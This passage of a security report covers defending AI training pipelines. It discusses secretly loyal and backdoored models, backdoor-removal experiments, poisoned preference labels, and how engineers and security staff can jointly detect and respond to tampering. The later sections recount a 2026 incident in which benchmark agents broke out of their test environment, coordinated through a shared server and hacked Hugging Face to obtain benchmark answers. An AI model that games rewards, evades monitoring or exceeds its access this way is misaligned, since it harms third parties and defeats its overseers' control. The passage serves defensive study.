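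The essay suggests looking for signs of the goal itself. Auditors could test whether a model reasons differently about an action when it helps one particular actor than when it helps others. They could also check whether the model considers helping that actor and then decides against it, either by reading its written reasoning or by measuring the probability of the actions it did not choose. Nobody has yet shown that these tests work on a broadly loyal model.

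Another essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful goals that nobody intended. It gives five reasons:

- Defenders can imitate the attacker's training method and study the traces it leaves.
- An attacker will probably direct an AI research assistant to do the work, and those instructions will appear in chat logs.
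- One attacker is unlikely to reach every AI company, so models from different companies can check one another.
- Catching and removing an attacker makes another attempt much harder, whereas an unintended goal may return in the next training run.
- The list of likely principals is short, with about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 more if it includes everyone with access to training systems.

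The last reason is the most useful for testing, because an auditor can test whether a model favours a named person but can't list every goal a model might acquire by accident. But testing 25 principals in 40 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, takes 20,000 conversations, and testing 2,000 principals would take 1.6 million. The list includes only officials, executives and technical staff, so it would omit a commercial rival of X.

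The other reasons depend on circumstances. The essay calls the first a weak claim, and its author expects one company to pull ahead, in which case no comparable company could check it. An employee who edits labels by hand leaves no instructions in a chat log. The argument is convincing as a comparison with misalignment, since investigators can look for the person behind a deliberate attack. But an attack can be easier to detect than misalignment and still be very hard to find.

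### Removing a backdoor

A defender who knows the trigger can try to remove the backdoor by editing the weights. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare the model's internal activity with and without the trigger and treat the average difference as the direction of the backdoor. They then edit the weights so that the changed layers produce no output along that direction. The direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so simply deleting it makes the model less safe. Their method preserves four refusal directions and reduced the success rate of code-injection backdoors to zero.

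A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only train the model further, without being sure that this will remove the backdoor. Training on clean preference labels disabled one backdoor described earlier, but reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not disable another. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B that tried a less obvious approach. The researchers planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to stop responding to that trigger, hoping this would also remove the first backdoor.

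Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some other cases, the original trigger began to cause the second backdoor's action instead. Training the second backdoor away then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, but five failures are too many for an agent that can move money. The researchers also found traces of the trigger in the internal activity of a model that appeared clean. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the original backdoor's success rate, and so can't tell whether a particular model is one of the failures.

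Returning to a clean checkpoint avoids this problem because the defender doesn't have to know what the attacker planted. If someone edited the preference store in March, the developer can go back to a model saved before training on those labels, restore the labels from a February copy, and retrain both the reward model and the language model. The developer can then use matched pairs to check whether the bias is gone. If it returns, it probably came from an earlier source, perhaps the starting model or dishonest votes already in the February copy.

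Retraining from a clean checkpoint costs more than editing the model and loses any improvements made since that checkpoint. It also requires knowing which checkpoint is clean, which the tests in this section cannot establish on their own.

### Why the developer still needs records

A test examines a sample of behaviour or looks for a known kind of trace, and an attacker who has read the published methods can design an attack that evades both. Provenance records instead list the data, code and people that contributed to a model, so the developer can trace a suspicious result to a batch of labels and find the last checkpoint trained without that batch.

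Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing every checkpoint and adding the results, data sources and training settings to its signed record. A bias that first appears between two checkpoints then has a limited number of possible causes. Ideally, auditors would repeat the training between those checkpoints to confirm that the recorded inputs produce the recorded weights. But training is not fully deterministic, so the weights can differ even without tampering. Saving the random seeds and the order of the data helps, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storing everything from every step to take too much space.

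Test results apply only to the copy that engineers tested, so the developer should regularly compare that copy's checksum with that of the model serving customers.

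## Detecting manipulation jointly with a security team

A strange login and a changed model can be signs of the same attack, but different people notice them. Engineers who train models see labels that don't fit with the rest, rewards that jump overnight, and a reward model that suddenly reverses its ranking of two familiar answers. Security staff see who signed in and from where, who gained new permissions, which machines exchanged data, and which files changed. They may not know that an account with an odd login casts votes that influence a model, and an engineer who finds odd votes about a particular firm can't tell whether the annotator really cast them.

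Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* explains the work of AI developers and security teams to each other. In one example, a leaked password lets someone alter stored training data, which affects every model trained on it. Martin and Mercer describe a gap between AI experts, who mostly don't think about insiders, and personnel-security specialists, who mostly don't think about AI systems as possible insiders.

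### Paired signals

The table pairs things that training staff might notice with things that security staff might notice at about the same time.

| Training staff notice | Security staff notice | Hostile explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several annotators start to favour firm X | Their accounts sign in from unfamiliar devices | Someone bought or stole the accounts | The vendor issued new laptops, and X improved its product |
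| The reward model reverses its ranking of answers about X | An account has just gained write access to the preference store | An insider flipped stored labels | A new data engineer added a batch of honest labels |
| The average reward jumps overnight | A grader's file changed late in the evening | Someone edited the grader to favour certain answers | An engineer repaired a broken test before a deadline |
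| A coding model passes nearly every test | A program in the sandbox opened the folder of hidden tests | Someone gave the model access to the answers | A wrong setting exposed the folder, and the model learned to use it |
| New demonstrations contain an unknown web address | The recording machine contacts an unknown server | Instructions hidden in a web page misled the agent | An approved website moved to a new host |
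| The training set has fewer labels than annotators submitted | An automated job's account signs in from a laptop | Someone used the job's password to delete labels | An engineer reran a failed job by hand and lost a batch |
| The model in service answers differently from the tested copy | The checkpoint's checksum has changed | Someone replaced the model | Engineers compressed the model to make it cheaper to run |

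A security alert and a suspicious voting pattern are stronger evidence of manipulation together than either is alone when their innocent explanations are unrelated, because both explanations would have to be true at once. Sometimes a single innocent event explains both. For example, if the vendor that supplies the raters opens an office in a country where X is popular, unfamiliar logins and votes favouring X will appear together.

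The speed of a change is a weaker clue to manipulation than official advice suggests. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies advise that slow changes probably reflect drift, the ordinary change in a system's data over time, while abrupt, dramatic changes more likely come from an attacker. That makes sense for an attacker who wants quick, visible damage. But buying one vote on a given topic each week would look like drift, and new labelling instructions can change thousands of honest votes in a day.

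OWASP suggests monitoring for suspicious changes to data, such as those made outside office hours. Checking for out-of-hours changes works better for salaried engineers than for annotators, who may live in several time zones and choose their own hours.

### Three accounts with unusual logins

Suppose someone steals the passwords of three of the hypothetical developer's 200 annotators and uses their accounts to cast 20 false votes about X. The attack works only if annotators can choose their tasks. The security team knows nothing about X, but it notices that the three accounts have signed in from unfamiliar devices in a country where the vendor has no staff.

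The three accounts hold 1,500 labels, including all 20 false ones. The filter from the earlier example catches 90% of false labels and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. When it was applied to the whole dataset, fewer than 2% of its flags were correct. When it is applied only to these accounts, it flags 18 false labels and about 15 honest ones, so 55% of its flags are correct.

The filter itself hasn't improved. The odds that a flagged label is false are

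odds = (false labels searched / honest labels searched) × (0.90 / 0.01)

This gives odds of (20 / 99,980) × 90, or 0.018, for the whole dataset and (20 / 1,480) × 90, or 1.2, for the three accounts. The login evidence multiplied the odds by 68, so it is nearly as informative as the filter, which multiplies them by 90.

The difference matters most when a person has to investigate each flag. At half an hour each, 33 flags take about two working days, while the 1,018 flags from the whole dataset take about three months. The investigator can also identify the target from the short list, because 18 of its 33 flags concern a single firm that appears in only 0.04% of the comparisons.

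If engineers had tagged every comparison with the firms it mentions, they could find this cluster without the security team by counting flags for each firm. But they would still have to ask whether three annotators sincerely liked X, and the logins are evidence that somebody else cast the votes.

Real login alerts also flag some honest accounts and miss some dishonest ones. The table shows how these errors change the result.

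| Accounts the filter searches | Labels searched | False labels flagged | Honest labels flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 100,000 | 18 | 1,000 | 2% |
| The three stolen accounts | 1,500 | 18 | 15 | 55% |
| The three stolen accounts and ten honest ones | 6,500 | 18 | 65 | 22% |
| Three stolen accounts that hold only half of the false labels | 1,500 | 9 | 15 | 38% |
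| Three honest accounts, while an insider votes from a fourth | 1,500 | 0 | 15 | 0% |

Even with ten false alarms about logins, searching the list is far better than searching everything. The serious failure is in the last row, where a bribed annotator signs in from the usual laptop at the usual time. The login records show nothing unusual, so a search limited to accounts with odd logins misses all 20 false labels. It also casts suspicion on three innocent people, and the developer may think the problem is solved.

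The developer should therefore use the logins to decide where to look first, but still check labels from other accounts. If it has the budget to relabel 200 comparisons, it can start with every flagged one from the suspect accounts and use the rest of the budget for a random sample of the other flags. In the insider's case, that sample would contain about three of the 18 false labels the filter had caught. Three reversed votes about the same firm would give engineers a reason to examine the other labels about X.

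When an employee edits the preference store, the 20 altered labels may carry the names of 20 annotators, none of whom did anything unusual. The security team can help more in this case by keeping its own copy of every label as the annotator submitted it. Comparing that copy with the preference store reveals all 20 changes without a filter, unless the employee can alter both.

### Logs that a security analyst can read

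Joint detection works only if the security team can interpret the training records. A training program might write "step 4200, mean reward 0.61", which an analyst can't interpret. A more useful entry would record that the average reward for answers about companies rose by four times its normal variation after a named engineer replaced version 17 of a grader with version 18. Engineers can write a small program that converts their logs into such entries and sends them to the system where the analysts already search for intruders.

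The entries should cover these events:

- An annotator submits, changes or withdraws a label.
- Someone changes the labelling instructions or the rule that assigns tasks.
- A person or an automated job writes to the preference store, a reward model, a grader or a checkpoint.
- Someone changes a reward's weight or its cap.
- A training run starts, with the versions of the data and graders it uses.
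- The share of votes for or against a subject, or the average reward for it, moves outside its normal range.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend logging every filter and transformation that a developer applies to its data. If investigators later find poisoned data, they can use the log to find the step that introduced it. Google's primer recommends the same kind of record for RLHF.

Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle for a small developer. At one kilobyte per entry, 100,000 labels and the 80,000 scores from a training run take about 180 megabytes. A large developer may produce billions of scores and would have to send summaries and keep the full records where an investigator can retrieve them.

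Every log entry also needs to identify the person or program that took the action. If five engineers share one account for starting training jobs, a log can show that the account changed a grader but not which engineer used it. NIST (2026), in a draft outline of security controls for AI, suggests giving training pipelines and monitoring programs their own unshared identities and limiting each automated account to specific datasets. The log should also record who started each job, because a job's name alone does little to help investigators find the person they need to question.

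The NSA asks whoever revises a dataset to digitally sign each revision. This makes it hard to alter a label under someone else's name. But a signature only shows which secret key was used, and that key may have been stolen.

The records have to match across systems before anyone can combine them. The labelling platform may call an annotator "A-117" while the login system uses an email address, and if two servers' clocks differ by an hour, an annotator's vote can appear to come before their login. The developer needs a protected table that links each annotator's identifiers, and all of its machines should set their clocks from the same source.

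Annotators' login records often belong to the vendor. To repeat the search of the three accounts, a developer has to obtain those records under its contract or make annotators sign in through its own system. The contract can also require the vendor to report password resets and shared devices within a day. A vendor's administrator could still omit incriminating entries, so a developer that can afford its own login system has reason to prefer it.

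### Writing rules and agreeing thresholds

A detection rule tells the software when to raise an alert. For labels, an engineer and an analyst have to write the rules together. For example, a rule could flag an account that signs in from a new device and, within a week, casts at least five votes about one firm, nearly all in the same direction. The analyst knows how often annotators change devices, and the engineer knows how often honest votes are this lopsided.

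Combining signals is also the best answer to alert fatigue, in which staff receive so many false alarms that they stop reading them carefully. Suppose that in an ordinary week 5% of the 200 accounts sign in from a new device and 2% cast unusually lopsided votes. Separate rules would raise 14 alerts a week. If the two events are unrelated, a rule that requires both would raise

200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2 false alarms a week

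or about one every five weeks. The number would be higher if the events had a common cause, such as the vendor's new office.

The combined rule can't catch the bribed annotator who uses the normal laptop, so the developer also needs a stricter rule that relies on votes alone. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations of an annotator and a subject on which honest opinion is evenly split. If the rule requires ten votes out of ten in the same direction, chance alone will produce about two false alarms. Requiring 15 out of 15 reduces the expected number to 0.06, but a briber who knows the rule can stop at 14 votes. Some annotators sincerely admire X and will trigger either version.

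Before turning a rule on, the teams can run it on three months of old records and count the alerts. If it would have raised 40 alerts a week and the staff only have time for 10, they should raise the threshold or add another condition. They should also write down what the rule will no longer catch, because if someone quietly raises a threshold after a busy week, nobody may ever lower it.

A combined alert can easily go unowned because the security analyst thinks it concerns labels, the engineers think it concerns logins, and each passes it to the other. Each alert rule therefore needs one named owner, with a deputy, who decides who investigates next and records why an alert was closed. The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025, likewise recommends that organisations make a person responsible for an AI system's actions and create AI-specific channels for sharing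 threat information.

### Rehearsing with marked labels

The teams can test their rules by planting false labels that will never reach a model. They can also use these labels to check whether they pass information to each other in time.

An exercise leader from outside both teams sets up three test accounts, which sign in from an unfamiliar device and cast 20 false votes about X. The leader keeps a sealed list of these votes, and a separate job removes every listed vote before training, whether or not anyone has found it. The teams know that exercises happen but not when. The exercise uses test accounts instead of real annotators' accounts so that no real worker comes under suspicion.

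| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share found | Planted labels found, divided by planted labels | One lucky discovery can reveal all 20 |
| Time to detection | Time from the first planted label to the first correct alert | An average leaves out exercises in which nobody noticed anything |
| False alarms | Alerts per week that turn out to be harmless | The number also falls if staff stop reporting doubts |

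If the 20 labels were independent, finding 18 of them would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. They are not independent, because an analyst who becomes suspicious of one account will probably find all the labels it submitted. A team therefore learns more from ten small exercises than from one exercise with 200 labels, though even eight successes out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 44% to 97%.

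The leader should compare the time to detection with the training schedule. If the developer trains on new labels every two weeks, finding the false ones after 16 days is too late to keep them out of the model. The leader should also record how long each team knew something before telling the other, since the teams may be able to shorten that delay without buying new software.

Later exercises should be harder. In one, the test accounts vote dishonestly but sign in normally. In another, the leader changes labels directly in a copy of the preference store. A third should contain no attack, only an unfamiliar login followed by ordinary votes, to test whether the teams accuse someone because of a coincidence.

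After each exercise, the developer can calculate what the filter and the login rule would each have found alone, using the same planted labels and staff time. The difference between those results and the joint result directly measures what cooperation added.

Banerjee and Aarne propose a more ambitious pair of exercises for leading AI companies. They separate the two because an attack on a model usually requires breaking into the company's systems and then exploiting the training process, and few testers are skilled at both. In one exercise, teams from American intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data and computers. In the other, specialist firms would start with various levels of access and try to corrupt a model. These firms would have full access and knowledge of the defences in early rounds, and would gradually lose both in later rounds, to find out how strong a defence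 has to be.

Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 US military exercise, as their precedent. An NSA team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, and found the defences inadequate. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the findings led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

They would run the exercises against models on isolated copies of the training systems, because corrupting a real run could waste millions of dollars. They aren't confident that such copies are realistic enough. Because the work is split, there is also no test of whether a security analyst who finds the break-in will tell the engineers which data to check. A developer that follows their plan should add at least one exercise that runs from a stolen password to a changed reward.

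### What official guidance asks for

The NSA's guide is the most specific official advice on protecting training data. The NSA issued it with CISA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend keeping a signed, append-only record of data changes, in which old entries can't be rewritten, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". They explicitly include RLHF data in their recommendation to sign revisions.

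The guide recommends that organisations check the database's certificate whenever a training run opens it. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes. They should also secure new data and user feedback as carefully as the original training data, and test the model again each time they add any. For a product that retrains every few hours, that would mean several rounds of testing a day.

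Some of the advice concerns data from the web. When a dataset is a list of web addresses, attackers can buy expired domains on the list and replace the material there. NSA estimates that controlling enough of a dataset for an effective attack costs about $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a collection of images and captions. Attackers can also edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot includes the edit before volunteers undo it. NSA cites an analysis that found attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. NSA's remedies include taking snapshots in a random order and trusting a caption only when it appears on many different websites.

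Other recommendations need adapting to preference labels. NSA suggests anomaly detection to remove suspicious items before training, but the filters researchers have tried on poisoned preferences performed poorly, and removing unusual votes can exclude honest minority views. NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned items, which helps against a narrow attack only if the new labels concern the same subject.

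NIST's guidance is less finished. The January 2026 outline calls for tools that track every interaction with training datasets and algorithms, automated methods to identify poisoning attempts, and alerts sent to the right staff at agreed thresholds. It also warns that small configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. A joint team needs this kind of monitoring, but the outline covers only predictive AI, such as forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants, and assumes that the organisation already has a moderate level of ordinary security. Event logging, reviews of audit records and provenance appear only in a list of controls that NIST may add.

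NIST planned a separate volume for AI developers and expected to finish the whole series in 2027. It had aimed to publish drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026, but the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only a 2025 concept paper and the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS that day to comply with an executive order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

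NIST has renamed the Cyber AI Profile the *Cyber SI Profile* for the same reason. The profile's page lists working sessions in April and May 2026 and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments", with no final version. Customers may ask a developer whether it complies with NIST's AI controls, but NIST has not finished them. The developer can still use both drafts as checklists.

NSA, NIST, OWASP and Google recommend these measures but don't report how many attacks the measures catch or how much the two teams gain by working together. Banerjee and Aarne report no results either, because their exercises are still a proposal. The 55% in the example of the three accounts is calculated from error rates chosen for illustration, so a developer should measure its own error rates before basing hiring decisions on such a figure.

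### Surveillance, exposed logs and cost

Joint detection requires a developer to record where annotators sign in, what devices they use and how they vote on model outputs. Many annotators are poorly paid gig workers, and a false alarm could cost one of them a week's income. The records can also reveal annotators' political opinions, and a firm that annotators have criticised might want to use the records to identify them.

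Dividing the information between the two teams limits the harm. Security staff can keep the login details and send the engineers only an account code and a warning, while the engineers keep the content of the votes. The rule's owner approves linking the code to a name only after the login and voting evidence both point to the same account. The developer should tell annotators what it records, delete login details after a fixed period, and keep paying people while it investigates an alert.

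There is little basis for going much further, such as recording keystrokes or filming people at work. Martin and Mercer write that only limited evidence supports many established personnel security practices. They also argue that high trust benefits an organisation in ways that go well beyond reducing insider incidents. An annotator who feels watched may start to vote the way the developer seems to want, which would corrupt the labels even with no attacker involved.

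The security system is another target. If it collects every prompt, label and reward, one break-in exposes all of them, possibly including the hidden tests for a coding model. The programs that gather logs run on many machines, often with broad permissions, and an intruder who takes one over might use it to alter a grader. These programs should be able to read the training records but not change them. The system analysts search every day can hold account codes, checksums and references to the full text, which is kept in a separate encrypted archive.

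The detection rules need protection too, since an attacker who can read them can stay just below their thresholds. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of data filters among several teams, so that no insider understands all of them. They acknowledge that this slows the work, may produce worse filters and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system. Dividing knowledge of detection rules would also hinder the cooperation between engineers and analysts that makes the rules useful. A reasonable compromise is to tell both teams the kinds of behaviour the rules detect, but show the exact thresholds only to the rules' owners.

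Banerjee and Aarne say that many of their security measures impose "significant productivity taxes", which is why companies avoid them. A company of ten people may have no security team, but it can still give every person and job a separate account, turn on the logs its storage provider offers, and pay an outside firm to hold a second copy of each submitted label. It can then compare that copy with the preference store before each training run without an analyst on duty.

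Such a company may not need the login search at first. Relabelling all 1,018 flagged comparisons would add only about 1% to its labelling costs, whereas a shared monitoring system needs someone to maintain it all year. The search becomes worthwhile when the company has to find out who cast the false votes or has too many flagged comparisons to relabel. Until then, it should at least keep the login records, because it can't recreate them after discovering an attack.

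## Responding to suspected manipulation and warning others

An alert usually arrives before anyone can prove an attack. For example, when three annotators' accounts show unfamiliar logins and cast 20 lopsided votes about firm X, the developer can't yet tell whether the accounts were stolen or there is an innocent explanation. If a training run is already using the votes, the developer has to act before finding out.

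The table lists the steps in order, who should decide each one, and what a wrong decision costs.

| Step | Who decides | Cost of acting on a false alarm | Cost of not acting on a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | The owner of the alert rule | A few hours of staff time | The attack continues |
| Pause training | Either team's person on call | Idle computers and a later release | The model learns from false rewards |
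| Preserve evidence | The security analyst | Storage, and extra copies of private data | Nobody can establish what happened |
| Cut access | The head of security, with the vendor or human resources | An honest worker loses access | More false votes, or deleted logs |
| Trace affected models | The head of machine learning | Sound models sit unused | A manipulated model stays in use |
| Return to a trusted checkpoint | The head of the product | Customers lose improvements | Customers keep getting manipulated answers |
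| Retrain | The head of machine learning | Computing costs | The bias returns in the next version |
| Verify and restart | An engineer and an analyst, with an executive's approval | Delay | The attack resumes |
| Notify others | An executive, with legal advice | Needless alarm, perhaps an unfair accusation | Others suffer the same attack |

The steps overlap in practice. A full report to outsiders has to wait for the investigation, but the vendor should hear about the three accounts within hours. It can check its own records, and the same accounts may be labelling for other customers.

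This section uses the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as its example. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the benchmark's answers. No outside attacker was poisoning their rewards, so the incident doesn't show how often people corrupt training signals. But OpenAI's staff had to make most of the decisions in the table, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates for many of them.

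In response to this and similar incidents, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operator's rules without being told to. It treats the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so poisoning falls outside its main definition. However, a team that has just noticed a strange reward can't yet tell whether the cause is poisoning or an agent acting without instruction, and the first steps are the same for both.

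### Triage and the decision to pause

Triage should take one analyst and one engineer about an hour. The analyst asks the vendor about new devices and checks whether the accounts are still active. The engineer finds out whether any reward model has trained on the votes and whether customers are using a language model trained with that reward model. At this point they only need to know how much harm would follow if the alert were real.

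Let p be the chance that the attack is real, C the cost of a needless pause, and D the cost of letting a real attack run on. Pausing is the better choice when

p · D > (1 − p) · C, which means p > C / (C + D)

If a day's pause wastes $2,000 of rented computing and a spoiled training run costs $40,000, the developer should pause whenever the chance that an alert is real exceeds about 5%. The combined rule for logins and votes produced 0.2 false alarms a week, or about ten a year. If the developer also expects one real attack a year and the rule catches it, an alert has roughly a 9% chance of being real, which is enough to justify a pause. The two separate rules would produce 14 alerts a week, each with about a 0.1% chance of being real, so staff should investigate those before stopping anything.

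The dollar figures are invented, but a pause is often much cheaper than a spoiled run, because a training job can save a checkpoint, stop, and resume from there later. D is higher than $40,000 if the model is about to reach customers.

A pause can be partial. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations may suspend far more than necessary if they don't understand how far an AI incident has spread. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends drawing up a decision tree beforehand to record what the organisation can isolate without breaking its product and the consequences of doing nothing.

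The decision tree for suspect labels can be short. If no reward model has used the labels, the developer sets them aside and lets training continue. If the current run depends on a reward model that used them, the developer stops the run. If a released model depends on them, the head of the product joins the response.

The person on call needs written authority to pause a run without asking anyone, since reaching an executive at night could take longer than the attack. Restarting should require more people, because a needless pause loses a day while a premature restart can repeat the damage. The American guidance described in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) appears to treat both decisions alike. It calls for executives to be more personally involved in pausing and in restarting, once they know the risks. Their involvement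 makes sense for a restart, or for a long pause that delays a product, but in the first hour it would mostly cause delay.

The developer should also name a substitute for each decision-maker in case that person is a suspect. If the evidence points to the head of security or an executive, a board member or an outside lawyer can take over that person's decisions.

### Preserving evidence and cutting access

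Before anyone makes repairs, the analyst copies the preference store, login records, reward model, grader and recent checkpoints to storage that neither team can alter, and records a checksum for each. The copy should include the false labels, which are the best evidence of what the attacker wanted. The analyst copies data from rented machines first, because it may disappear when the training job ends.

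Pausing training before suspending the accounts lets the analyst spend an hour copying records without alerting whoever is using the accounts. Annotators can't see that a run has stopped, and their votes can't reach a model while it is stopped. But if the suspect can write to the preference store or the logs, the head of security should cut access at once and accept that some evidence may be lost.

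Finding everything an intruder could have read or created takes longer than suspending a few accounts. On 5 July, after agents had taken control of a shared server, OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 19 July a different model found key material that the earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain administrator access. By the early hours of 20 July, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

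The developer should replace every password and key that a suspect account could read, and look for new accounts, altered permissions and scheduled jobs. An annotator's account may give access to none of these, but an engineer's may give access to the grader's signing key. If that key was stolen, every grader signed since the theft is suspect.

### Tracing the labels and restoring a model

Suppose the 20 false votes entered the preference store on 3 March. On 10 March the developer trained a reward model on them, then used it in a training run that ended on 14 March. Customers received the resulting language model on 20 March, and it also wrote the answers for April's comparisons. Even if all of April's annotators were honest, they were judging answers from a model that already leaned towards X.

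One small batch of votes has now affected two models and a second batch of labels. Any smaller model trained to imitate the released one counts as affected too. An engineer can find these models and labels with a search if the provenance records are good, but otherwise has to ask colleagues what they remember.

OpenAI's experience suggests that staff's memory and goodwill aren't enough to ensure that every suspect model is shut down. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the suspect family of research models was shut down, and the company had locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the main suspect model. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint from the suspect family, which few people used.

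A trusted checkpoint is one that the developer finished before the first suspect label arrived and whose checksum still matches. If investigators are unsure of that date, they should favor an older checkpoint, though it may lack a recent safety fix. The head of the product should make the final choice because customers will notice the change. While engineers prepare the old version, they can temporarily instruct the current model not to recommend X or its rivals, much as OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions before restoring the previous version.

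The engineers then retrain without the suspect labels. If matched pairs show that those labels barely changed the reward model, the engineers can reasonably wait to exclude them until the next scheduled version and save the cost of a special run.

Someone who did not do the retraining should verify the result. That person uses matched pairs to check that the preference for X is gone, while the analyst confirms that the old passwords and keys no longer work. The two teams should write down the conditions for restarting before they know the result, because people under pressure to meet a release date judge doubtful test results more favorably.

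### Where the warnings stopped at OpenAI

The table follows the main signals. The agents were copies of OpenAI's models, each working on its own task with tools.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who had it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging notes through a shared server and reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team | OpenAI describes no response |
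| 27 June | Scanning of the internal research network | Security responders | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage, then signs that agents controlled the server | Incident responders | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion | Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Anyone who read it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
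| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the server | OpenAI's security staff | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that both companies recognised | Both companies | OpenAI told Hugging Face of the probable connection |

Fifty-five days passed between the first observation and the match. For most of that time, OpenAI's staff collectively knew enough to be worried, but the knowledge was scattered.

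By 27 June at least two groups had seen agents using the server as a message board. Yet OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know of the board or appreciate what the messages meant. It does not say whether the internal team had reported what it saw in May. If the team told no one, it needs a clear list of things to report. If it told someone who didn't pass the report on, there needs to be a named recipient who must answer such reports.

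The decision of 27 June is the most instructive. The alert worked, and responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run within their own company. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let it continue. They may have assumed that scanning a network was part of the job, because the benchmark tests hacking. An engineer who knew the test could have told them that the agents should have attacked only their assigned targets. Staff who guard training signals can make the same mistake if they trace an odd change in the preference store to a training job but don't check whether the job was supposed to make it.

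In early July, responders treated the problem mainly as a flaw in the server. They rebuilt it, closed the routes they had found and reported the flaw to the server's maker, JFrog. These repairs were sensible, but they couldn't change what a model had learned in training. Some of the agents came from a research model that had trained while the message board and the internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar probing. The rebuilt server went online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later.

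This part of the incident most resembles a corrupted training signal, although the cause was reward hacking. Likewise, restoring a preference store after an attack does not change the existing reward model. In both cases the security team can fix the vulnerability, but only the machine-learning team can determine which models have already learned from what it let through.

After Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent was behind its intrusion, OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone asking at that stage whether its own agents might be the intruders, although responders had found them in control of an internal server twelve days earlier. That question is much easier to ask in hindsight, but it would still be a good standing rule for any company to check its own systems when a partner reports an attack that resembles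 something it has seen.

The match on 20 July depended on preserved evidence. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. Together these clues made a strong case, though any one of them might have been a coincidence.

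Delay allowed further harm even on the last day. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's own stores and took control of an underlying machine.

OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It has not published how many other alerts the on-call staff were handling in June. If they saw dozens of harmless scans a week, their decision was more understandable than it looks in a table that lists only the signals that mattered.

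No independent investigator has confirmed or disputed this account of the response. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did and why, but excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies, so they made no findings on either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and the ability to run the models.

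### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a new procedure for the most serious alerts. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams together. Unless the teams can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The later technical report adds further plans. The table separates what OpenAI described as finished or in use from what it still planned to do.

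| Change | Status when OpenAI described it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Finished | OpenAI's statement |
| Paging the three teams together | In use | No count of alerts or response times |
| Pausing unless staff show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | In use, as an expectation | No count of pauses |
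| Sending an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity | A goal | None |
| Monitoring all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required | An estimate of its cost |
| Stopping tests automatically if nobody answers a page | In development | None |
| Defined decision rights | Planned | None |

Paging the teams together addresses the failure of 27 June, because the people who understand the network and the people who understand the test would see the same alert. The 30-minute rule would also stop a run unless somebody found sufficient reason to continue it, whereas the June run continued by default.

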